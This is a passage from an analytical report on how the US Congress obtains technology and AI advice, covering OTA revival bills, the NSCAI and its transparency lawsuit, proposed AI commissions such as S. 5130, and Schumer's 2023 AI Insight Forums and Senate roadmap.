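Neither agency has a board with equal numbers from both parties, as OTA did. GAO takes advice from outside experts, but it does not routinely bring together the mix of officials, companies, campaigners and other users that OTA did in 1985. Fred Wood, who directed OTA's surveillance study, considered participation by organised groups a basic principle of the office, but conceded that it was slow and could leave some people out. Critics said OTA never learned to use the informed views of lay people, as the Danish Board of Technology did with its citizens' panels.

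GAO's technical work is also vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the agency's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that GAO would lose 63% of its staff, stop giving technical assistance and reduce its investment in science and technology. No statute requires GAO to do technology assessments. Congress has asked for them through the reports that accompany its spending bills.

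The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has had an office similar to OTA since 1990. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee decides what they study. The Bundestag usually publishes the final reports as parliamentary papers. Unlike OTA's staff, the researchers are not employees of the legislature. They can therefore draw on a large technical university, but members have less direct control over who does the work.

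### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by giving it money and appointing a new board and council. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, then introduced a bill to rename the office and revise its duties, with 51 co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. New versions had 31 co-sponsors in the next Congress and 11 in the one after, all Democrats, but none of the bills advanced.

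Takano tried again on 29 October 2026, this time with a Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who had co-written the draft AI bill published that June. Three other Democrats joined them. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) includes a statement from one of the three, Sean Casten, who said he felt able to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene editing of wild populations.

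The bill would require the new Congressional Office of Technology to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could work there for up to a year. This might keep the office's knowledge of AI current, although people on leave from AI companies would bring back some of the conflicts of interest that OTA was supposed to avoid. The office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

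Supporters still have to explain why Congress needs a third agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes GAO as mainly an evaluator of existing programmes, in almost the same words OTA used in 1995. The description was fair then, but it now omits the team GAO set up in 2019. The better arguments for a separate office are that it would have a bipartisan board and could produce both long studies and quick answers.

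Funding is another difficulty. The bill specifies none, and the most recent request was for $6 million. OTA received $21.3 million in its last full year, about $33 million in 2019 prices. At the requested amount, the new office would start with less than a fifth of OTA's budget, and it would face a two-week deadline.

A more modest plan would strengthen GAO's existing science team by writing it into law. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body created by Congress, has drafted a bill to do this, according to its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a second draft, which would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser, as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended after a study Congress ordered in 2018. In July 2026 NSCEB was still seeking sponsors for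 both drafts. Takano's bill has until early January 2027 to pass.

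## Advisory commissions created by law

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which drafted the two alternatives to Takano's bill, is an advisory commission. Congress creates these temporary bodies by law to study a question and report on it, and they have no power to regulate. A commission can spend years on a subject that a committee might cover in a few hearings. Its members usually include outside experts and sometimes legislators.

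The founding statute largely determines what a commission can do. It sets the task, specifies who appoints the members, and may require members to have particular expertise. It also sets the reporting deadlines, the powers to hold hearings and obtain documents, the budget, and the closing date. Legislators can adjust these terms to suit their goals (Straus 2022, *Designing Congressional Commissions*). The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Commissions*, urges careful drafting because commissions are temporary and often have little time. Reported spending ranges from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $13 million per commission, much of it on staff and consultants.

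### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act of August 2018, almost five months after Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to establish such a commission. Its task was to review how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security needs, and ethics was one of nine subjects the act listed for review under that instruction. The act authorised $10 million for the work, according to *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018).

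Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one, HSToday reported. The chairs and senior minority members of six committees made the 12 congressional choices, so each party had six. The president's party and the two secretaries together filled nine seats, and the other party filled six.

The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who still advised the board of its parent company. Four other members held senior jobs at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell cloud computing. Those four held just over a quarter of the seats, about three times the corporate share of witnesses at hearings from 1960 to 2018. The rest included a former deputy defence secretary, a university president, two investors and Jason Matheny, who later testified to the House science committee as head of RAND. No member worked for a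 union or a privacy group.

The commission also talked to hundreds of people who were not members, from companies, universities, civil society and government, according to its executive director, Yll Bajraktari. In the final report's *Letter from the Executive Director*, he wrote that nearly all of them agreed the country urgently needed to invest more in AI, a view that could be expected from people who build or study AI for a living.

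### Closed meetings and a lawsuit

In its first year, NSCAI held dozens of meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the commission in September 2019 for its records and for notice of future meetings. EPIC sued about two weeks later.

The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their papers available while their work is under way.

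The government first argued that NSCAI was not an agency, so nobody could demand its records. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that it was an agency, because Congress had placed it in the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. It also argued that NSCAI's members were permanent part-time federal employees, and the Advisory Committee Act exempts committees made up entirely of such employees.

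In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments and ruled that the commission had to open its meetings. Congress could put one body under both laws, and the members worked irregularly for a temporary body while holding other jobs. Congress had also exempted other bodies from the Advisory Committee Act by name in the same 2018 statute, as *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) stresses.

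NSCAI scheduled its first public full meeting for 20 July 2020 (EPIC 2020), almost two years after Congress created it. The two sides settled the rest of the case a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The records EPIC obtained show that one outside presentation to the commission endorsed using AI to screen job applicants and wearable devices to track employees' conversations and movements. The presentation did not commit NSCAI to anything, but groups that oppose such tools had no chance to hear it and respond.

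### From recommendations to defence bills

NSCAI issued its *First Quarter Recommendations* in March 2020, a year before its final report was due, and made more recommendations at intervals afterwards. It did this partly to have proposals ready in time for that year's authorisation and budget bills. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a proposal that is ready by spring has a good chance of being included in a bill.

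The House's version of the next defence act contained 11 provisions from those first recommendations, most of them about recruiting and training people with AI skills. James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the work, gave that figure at a September 2020 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). He sponsored the provisions with Stefanik, who had proposed the commission. The final act included several NSCAI recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*.

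The recommendations behind those 11 provisions came out four months before the first public meeting, so McFadden's June 2020 ruling came too late to give the public access to the discussions that produced them.

The members unanimously approved the final report at a public online meeting on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). They called for more research spending and for the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The report's *Appendices and Blueprints* contain draft legislation and a table of recommended funding, which spared committee staff much of the work of drafting a bill. The commission planned to spend its last six months getting proposals into the next defence act (Defense Daily, *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*).

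That act required the defence secretary to report to Congress on the department's response to the commission's recommendations, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. Advisers seldom get a guaranteed reply. In this case the Pentagon had to give one, but Congress did not have to explain which recommendations it had itself rejected.

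Proposals about staff and research money fit easily into a defence bill and have few opponents, but limits on AI are harder to pass. EPIC acknowledged that the commission had recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to suggest legal restrictions. But the commission proposed no restrictions of its own and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. EPIC had asked for firm limits in its comments, so it was writing as a party whose advice had been rejected. Still, after more than two years of work, the commission left the question of legal limits to another advisory body.

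Congress repeated the model with the biotechnology commission, which it created in the same act that required the Pentagon's reply, according to CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked at the same time as NSCAI and included Langevin, also got proposals into the 2021 defence act. They included a national cyber director in the White House, WisPolitics noted.

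Congress has also set up AI advisory bodies inside the executive departments. Under the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary appoints the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which dates from the 2021 defence act. A newer steering committee on the future of AI works under the defence secretary and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. These bodies advise Congress, but the departments control their membership.

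### The National AI Commission bill of 2023

NSCAI's mandate covered national security. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman testified to the Senate, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a commission on regulating AI in general. His bill, the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), had ten co-sponsors, five from each party, according to its entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker.

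The bill would have split the commission's 20 seats evenly between the parties. The four party leaders in Congress would each have appointed three members, and the president eight, including four from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders. The bill also listed four kinds of background (computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, and government) and barred any one of them from supplying a majority.

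Lieu's bill aimed to regulate AI, whereas NSCAI's statute had aimed to advance it. The commission it proposed was to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" in its final report. It was also to sort AI uses by risk, including any whose risks were unacceptable, and advise whether a new structure should oversee the most powerful general-purpose systems.

Rep. Ted Lieu admitted that members of Congress didn't know enough about AI. In his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, he argued that a commission would show the public the reasoning and information behind its recommendations. The bill did little to guarantee this, since it required no public hearings and the commission would have sent its reports to Congress and the president.

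Appointers had 45 days to name all 20 members. An interim report, with proposals for any urgent action, was due six months after the last appointment, and a final report six months after that. A follow-up a year later would have covered new developments. Because the schedule began only with the last appointment, one leader who failed to name a member could have delayed every report.

The House referred the bill to its science committee on the day Lieu introduced it. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

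### The Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act

Three years later, on 23 July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, S. 5130, which would create a smaller, longer-lasting commission. The United States Commission on Human Dignity would advise on the ethics of AI, robotics, biotechnology, neurotechnology and new clinical technologies.

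The sponsors argue that nobody examines ethical questions as a whole because each federal agency can deal with them only in its own field. Their summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, cites earlier bioethics commissions as a model. In the committee's press release, *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, Cruz also stresses American leadership in technology, while Warnock refers to technology's "potential problems and perils".

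Members would need expertise in philosophy, ethics, civil rights, religion, social science, science, technology, medicine or law. The bill would direct the commission to defend human dignity in federal science policy, and it describes a person as unique, embodied and "endowed with a rational and moral nature", whatever their abilities or condition. A philosopher who rejected part of that description could serve, but would still have to work from it.

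The commission's most unusual duty is to take testimony in public from "affected members of the public", as well as from philosophers, ethicists, religious leaders, social scientists, scientists, technologists, doctors and legal scholars. Congressional committees seldom hear from ordinary citizens. The bill's list of witnesses does not include companies, trade associations or unions as such, though a technologist who testifies may well work for a company.

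The duty is light, however. The bill does not define "affected" or specify how many people must testify, so one patient at one hearing might satisfy it. The commission also does not have to explain what it did with the testimony.

The commission would send an annual report with findings, policy options and recommendations to the president and the Senate Commerce and House Science committees. The Office of Technology Assessment offered options but did not make recommendations. Members of the commission who disagreed could publish dissents. Either committee could ask the commission to evaluate an existing federal programme, and agencies would have to supply information on request. The commission could not issue rules or compel anyone to act.

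Under S. 5130, the public would have weaker rights to information than it won against NSCAI. McFadden's ruling on records depended on NSCAI being in the executive branch. S. 5130 puts its commission in the legislative branch, so a records request on the same grounds would probably fail. Hearings would be public, but the bill has no rule on whether the members must deliberate in public. The members would have to give the two committees access to their papers.

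The bill authorises $2 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, but Congress must still provide the money in a spending bill. The total of $10 million, for five years and five fields of technology, equals what the 2018 act set aside for NSCAI in a single year. The commission would run until 1 October 2032, but fiscal year 2031 ends on 30 September 2031, so it would have no authorised funding for its last year.

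### Who would hold the majority

The president would appoint five of the 17 members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint four each, two of them on the recommendation of the minority leader in the same chamber. The chairs and senior minority members of the two committees would pick the last four. If everyone chose by party, the seats would fall as follows:

| Appointer | Seats | President's party | Other party |
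|---|---|---|---|
| President | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Senate majority leader | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speaker of the House | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaders of the two committees | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Control of Congress does not affect which party has a majority on the commission. A Speaker of either party would pick two members from their own party and take two names from the other. The president's five seats decide the majority, and this bill, unlike Lieu's, does not require the president to take names from the other party.

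Nine members would make a quorum, the number who must be present for the commission to do business. The 11 could therefore hold a valid meeting and vote on their own, which the six could not do. The members would elect a chair and vice chair by majority vote, with neither post reserved for the minority. The chair would hire the staff with the approval of the two committees.

President Trump's five choices, a majority of the commission, would also serve through most of the next presidency. Members serve five-year terms, and nobody can remove them without cause. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the appointers took the full 180 days allowed, the terms would run until mid-2032, only a few months before the commission closes.

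Commissioners don't always vote with whoever appointed them. NSCAI had a nine-to-six split by the same count, and its members approved the final report unanimously. But the two parties largely agree on competition with China. They disagree far more about embryo research and the place of religion in public policy, which a commission on human dignity would find hard to avoid. Dissents would make a split visible but wouldn't let the minority change the recommendations.

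### Support and objections

Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, a research institute, fully supports the commission, according to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026). Ravitsky argues that working out principles in advance helps regulators and courts, and reduces the problems a new technology causes as it spreads. Some of the examples come from medicine, such as what doctors should tell patients about the use of AI in their care, and what to do about people who treat chatbots as therapists.

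Ravitsky's reservation is that the commission's discussions would be limited without AI developers and other people from the private sector. Developers could qualify through their expertise in technology, but the bill reserves no seats for them. NSCAI, by contrast, drew its chair and four other members from a handful of large companies. Reserving a few seats for developers would address Ravitsky's concern without relying on large companies as much as NSCAI did, though the commission would write its own conflict-of-interest policy.

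Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the commission might end up fairly partisan because one party controlled every branch of government when the sponsors introduced the bill. The division of seats supports his concern, but for a slightly different reason, since only the president's appointments create the imbalance.

Jonker also found the bill too narrow. It concentrates on bioethics and seems to leave out lost jobs, deepfakes, automated accounts and the environmental effects of data centres, which Jonker thinks most people care about more. The bill does require the commission to watch for threats to human dignity in federal science and technology policy generally. That could include faked intimate images or job losses, though data centres' electricity use would be harder to include. Jonker accepts that one commission need not cover everything,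 but worries most that this could be the main place where Cruz's plans for AI allow any discussion of its social effects.

### Baird's six-month commission

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, proposed a much faster commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). It would make an initial report within six months, and its members would come from both parties and from government and the private sector. They would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and companies, including AI developers.

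Baird would have the commission answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the duties of those who develop AI and those who deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

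These are closer to Lieu's questions than to Cruz and Warnock's. One practical advantage of putting committee leaders on the commission is that the people who agree to the report could also schedule votes on it.

Baird relies on two precedents. The Aspin–Brown Commission reviewed the intelligence agencies in the 1990s, when some in Congress thought the CIA had lost its purpose with the end of the Cold War. The commission proposed turning the agencies towards new threats, including international terrorism. The 9/11 Commission studied the attacks of September 2001, and Congress then enacted recommendations from the commission.

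The 9/11 case is weaker evidence that commissions can work quickly than it seems. The six-month achievement Baird describes was the work of a private task force, which the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002 and Baird, then the foundation's chief executive, helped lead. The task force proposed that agencies share intelligence more freely while protecting civil liberties, and some agencies began doing so. The official commission took up these ideas over the next 20 months. The main intelligence reform became law in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks.

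The Aspin–Brown commission shows a different limit. If it did identify terrorism as a priority years before most Americans understood the danger, that was not enough to prepare the government for the 2001 attacks. Both precedents suggest that commissions can reach agreement on a hard subject, but they are weaker evidence that Congress acts promptly on a commission's advice.

### Do commissions delay action?

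A legislator who doesn't want to vote on AI can say that the commission should finish first. Lieu and the other sponsors anticipated this, and Section 2 of their bill stated that the commission was not meant to delay any law Congress thought necessary in the meantime. Such a statement has no legal force, but it would have made the excuse a little harder to use. Baird addresses the problem by asking for some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews.

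NSCAI's record mostly contradicts the charge of delay. It published recommendations as it worked, and Congress enacted some of them before the final report came out. It did worse on limits to AI, where it left the question to others, and EPIC accused it of putting off the issue.

If Congress had passed Lieu's bill on the day it was introduced and everyone had met the deadlines, the commission's final report would have arrived in August 2024. Congress created no such commission, yet by December 2026 it had still not passed a general law regulating AI. This doesn't prove that a commission would have helped, but it suggests that something other than a commission was delaying legislation.

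The schedule is the more practical concern. NSCAI held its first full meeting in March 2019, seven months after the president signed the defence act. S. 5130 allows 180 days for appointments alone, about as long as Baird allows for the whole initial report. Baird hoped Congress would have advice by the spring of 2027. To meet that date, Congress would have to pass a law almost immediately and choose the members within weeks, and the commission would have to start work with borrowed staff. Borrowing staff is realistic, since NSCAI borrowed some from government departments.

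S. 5130 is unlikely to delay other AI laws, because no other bill depends on it and its sponsors do not describe it as a first step towards regulation. It is also unlikely to inform them soon, because even if it became law in December 2026, the first annual report might not appear until 2028.

The U.S. Senate's official record of the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) shows its introduction and referral to the Commerce Committee. Cruz, who chairs the committee, could have put the bill on its agenda, but it appears to have had no hearing or markup by early December. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could still try to attach it to a larger bill, as Congress did with NSCAI in 2018.

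## The Senate's AI forums and the House AI task force

In June 2023, the month Ted Lieu introduced his commission bill, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced a series of meetings he called AI Insight Forums. Unlike a commission, the forums did not require Congress to pass a law. Schumer could invite people to the Capitol and ask his colleagues to come and listen. He held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. House leaders set up a 24-member AI task force in February 2024.

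### Schumer's case for the forums

Schumer announced the forums in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript (CSIS, 2023), he said Congress had long experience of health care and defence but was in many ways "starting from scratch" on AI, and even experts weren't sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He complained that in hearings each member gets five minutes and spends them on a different issue. At that pace, he thought, the technology would have changed before Congress could act. He wanted developers, scientists, advocates and workers, including some sceptics, to argue around one table while senators listened.

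Congress had more to build on than he suggested. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had delivered its final report two years earlier, and the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed to many recent AI initiatives by Congress and the executive branch.

Schumer expected committees to keep holding hearings and to write the bills, and he did not intend the forums to replace them. In October 2023 he told the Senate that its committees had already held more than 15 AI hearings that year, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. These included the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings.

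Three senators hosted the forums with Chuck Schumer: Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. In the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), the four explained that AI does not fall neatly under any one committee. They first held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last one classified, and then invited every senator and the relevant staff to each forum.

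### How the forums worked

The first forum was due to last at least six hours, split between morning and afternoon. The press and public could not attend. Schumer and his co-hosts questioned the 22 speakers in the morning session, and other senators could not ask questions or make remarks, according to Axios. The schedule described the series as a dialogue between experts.

Later forums were shorter. The one on innovation lasted three hours. The one on high-impact uses of AI, such as lending and health care, lasted two hours and had 16 speakers, which left them at most seven and a half minutes each on average. Dominique Harrison, who works on technology and racial equity, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but had no time to speak again. By the last forum, each host was moderating a section. Schumer led the discussion of innovation and competition with China, according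 to his *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), and the other three led the rest.

Schumer's office posted the speakers' written statements online, for example in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. These show what each speaker wanted senators to know, but not what happened when speakers disagreed. To learn that, the public had to rely on official summaries, leaks and interviews, many of which are collected in the *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) on the website Tech Policy Press.

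The table uses Miller's lists of speakers and senators. The attendance figures for the forums on innovation and high-impact uses are estimates from VentureBeat and from the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

| Date (2023) | Topic | Speakers | Senators present for at least part, besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | More than 60 |
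| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 16 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No count |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | About 10 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across both forums that day |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | See above |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

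### Who spoke

The nine forums had 161 speakers, four of whom took part in two forums: Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI; Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir; Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association; and Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

Miller counts 13 people from labour unions among the 127 attendees of the first seven forums. The attendee lists show 14 if Ballantyne is counted as a union representative. Either way, unions had about a tenth of the places, more than four times their share of witnesses at congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. They had no witnesses at the Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024.

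Government officials made up over a third of witnesses in the historical data, but the only two in office who attended the forums were Michigan's secretary of state and Utah's lieutenant governor, both at the forum on elections. Senators therefore heard little in these meetings from the people who would have to enforce an AI law. Ordinary citizens were no better represented than at hearings. Rick Beato, a musician with a YouTube channel, perhaps came closest to being one, but he attended as a professional with a stake in copyright.

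Across the first six forums, 44 of the 108 attendees came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Miller's civil society group is broad, since it includes unions and think tanks as well as civil rights organisations. The mix also varied a good deal from one forum to the next. The workforce forum is a useful example because its 15 speakers fall into four groups:

| Sector | Speakers' organisations | Number | Share |
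|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Communications Workers of America, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, National Nurses United, UNITE HERE (hospitality), United Food and Commercial Workers | 5 | 33% |
| Companies | Accenture, Indeed, Mastercard, Microsoft | 4 | 27% |
| Universities | Dakota State University, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, University of Virginia | 3 | 20% |
| Think tanks | American Enterprise Institute, Center for American Progress, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | 3 | 20% |

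Miller calls all four company speakers tech industry leaders, but Mastercard sent its chief people officer, who could speak for a large employer as much as for a technology firm. Among the think tanks, the Center for American Progress is on the left and the American Enterprise Institute is on the right. Classifying speakers by employer therefore doesn't show how their views divided.

At the opening forum, by contrast, nine of the 22 speakers were chief executives of technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Counting a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and the former heads of Google and Microsoft, 12 speakers came from technology companies. Two more led trade associations, three came from unions, and only one, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, came from a university.

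Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre on responsible AI at New York University and spoke at a later forum, was unhappy about this imbalance because the opening event was probably the most visible. It also drew by far the most senators, so most of those who attended only one forum heard mainly from company leaders.

Miller judged the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of all. Eleven of its 21 speakers worked for technology, defence, consulting or investment firms or led a trade association. Two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, took part, as did one union. Schumer opened by asking Schmidt about the need to develop AI for defence and intelligence. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, later objected when companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI, saying that the money belonged to taxpayers.

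### The argument over closed doors

In June 2023, before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Schumer to object to the Senate's private AI briefings, according to VentureBeat. The group wanted Congress to do its work in public hearings and to publish any risks senators had identified. After the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why the press could not come in.

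The Senate's rules on transcripts and minority witnesses did not apply, because no committee was meeting, though the hosts came equally from both parties.

The main defence of holding the forums in private was that participants would speak candidly. Schumer said after the opening forum that they had "talked to each other unvarnished", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the White House, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly when they are not tied to public talking points, but that nobody can hold them to what they say.

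One exchange at the forum on risk illustrates both points. Schumer gave each of the 17 speakers thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the chances that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, would end in disaster or turn out well. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, put the chance of disaster at a double-digit percentage. Several others said zero. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that those who said zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, such as company employees and investors.

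If Russell was right, the senators learned something useful about their advisers that prepared statements would have hidden. But people can have other reasons for giving a low number. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, put the danger in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Without a transcript, the public can't compare the speakers' answers with who employs them. It has only Russell's impression, and he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

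The hosts also wanted opponents to meet. An Adobe director attended the elections forum, where Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League raised press reports that the software company had been selling AI-made images of the Israel–Gaza conflict. Adobe had labelled the images correctly, but Eisenstat argued that a label does little once people start sharing an image. At the forum on high-impact uses, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI described how its software had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers, and a union leader replied that employers had used such tools to watch workers.

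These were real disagreements, although a committee can also produce them by seating opponents on one panel. The loose format also had a drawback. Several people told Miller that Clearview's chief executive had a notable share of the speaking time. In a hearing, the chair could have prevented this more easily by enforcing time limits.

Sometimes the two sides were already talking outside the forums. At the copyright forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed a draft bill to give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger protection for free speech before it would support the bill, and was already working on changes with the sponsors' staff.

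The argument that private meetings encourage candour is weakest for the opening forum. In private, legislators can ask basic questions without looking uninformed, and the German Marshall Fund thought the forums should allow this. But most senators had to sit through the opening forum in silence, so it had the disadvantages of secrecy without one of its main benefits. The German Marshall Fund also doubted the value of chief executives' prepared remarks.

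Schumer also defended the forums by saying that the guest list was balanced and the Senate was engaged. More than 65 senators, around two-thirds of the chamber, came on 13 September. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters that she had expected "a nothingburger" but learned a lot. Subcommittees have far fewer members, so few of their hearings could reach as many senators.

Attendance then fell quickly. On 1 November mostly staff attended the sessions because senators had to vote on a spending package, and by December only two senators apart from the hosts came to the forum on risk. Miller's lists for the last five forums include just one Republican other than Rounds and Young, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. The lists may have missed people who came only briefly, but the series clearly didn't keep a wide bipartisan audience.

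Falling attendance by senators matters less if their staff kept coming. About 60 staff members attended the innovation forum, according to VentureBeat. Senate staff draft many bills and help choose hearing witnesses, so the forums may have had more influence through them than through senators who attended only the opening forum.

At that opening event Schumer asked who thought the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every speaker raised a hand. Venkatasubramanian thought this shifted the later discussion from whether to regulate to how. But the speakers disagreed about who should regulate, with some wanting a new agency and others wanting to rely on existing bodies. Young said in late November that he was "a little surprised" by how little the speakers had disagreed, and that he expected labour issues to be the most divisive.

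### The Senate roadmap

After the last forums, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. The hosts had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer had promised legislation within months. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, more than five months after the series ended.

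Its clearest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency funds to close the gap. The four senators took the figure from NSCAI's final report. Schmidt had spoken at two forums and NSCAI's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, at one. Their presence may have encouraged the senators to use the figure, but the senators also had a good reason to do so, because a commission that Congress created had already worked it out.

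They were more cautious about limits on AI. They said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI systems and their developers. They asked committees to look for gaps in those laws and, "if necessary", to impose requirements such as testing or transparency on high-risk uses, case by case. They also asked committees to consider a ban on social scoring and to write a bill covering AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

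The workforce chapter is a good test of how much the speakers influenced the senators. After the workforce forum, the head of National Nurses United called on Congress to make employers show that AI tools are safe and fair, and to guarantee nurses the right to bargain over AI. The president of the Communications Workers of America asked for a ban on abusive workplace surveillance and a right to appeal an AI's decision to a human. The senators included none of these four requests in the chapter. They encouraged companies to consult unions, and asked committees to work on retraining, study job losses and consider easier immigration for skilled scientists and engineers.

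The roadmap's most specific promise was research funding, which industry speakers had concentrated on at the innovation forum. But the forums probably confirmed Schumer's priorities more than they created them, because he had called innovation his "North Star" in a speech in June 2023, three months before the opening forum. He gave that speech after months of talks with more than a hundred developers, executives, researchers and advocates, and what companies told him then may have influenced him more than the forums did.

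Four senators from two parties also had to agree on every line. Young said they accepted vagueness where they needed it to reach agreement, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found the word "legislation" 32 times in the roadmap, but rarely with an explicit call for guardrails. It still thought a careful reader could tell where the Senate was heading.

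Critics complained that the roadmap lacked specific proposals. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Schumer replied that it was meant to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bills that could pass before the end of the year. His reply is consistent with his 2023 speech. It also means that the forums added a stage before the committees' work instead of saving the time he had complained hearings took.

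Almost all civil society groups reacted negatively to the Senate AI report, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Civil rights and economic justice advocates objected most strongly, arguing that the senators had put industry's interests ahead of the public's. Some of the critics had spoken at the forums.

### The critics' shadow report

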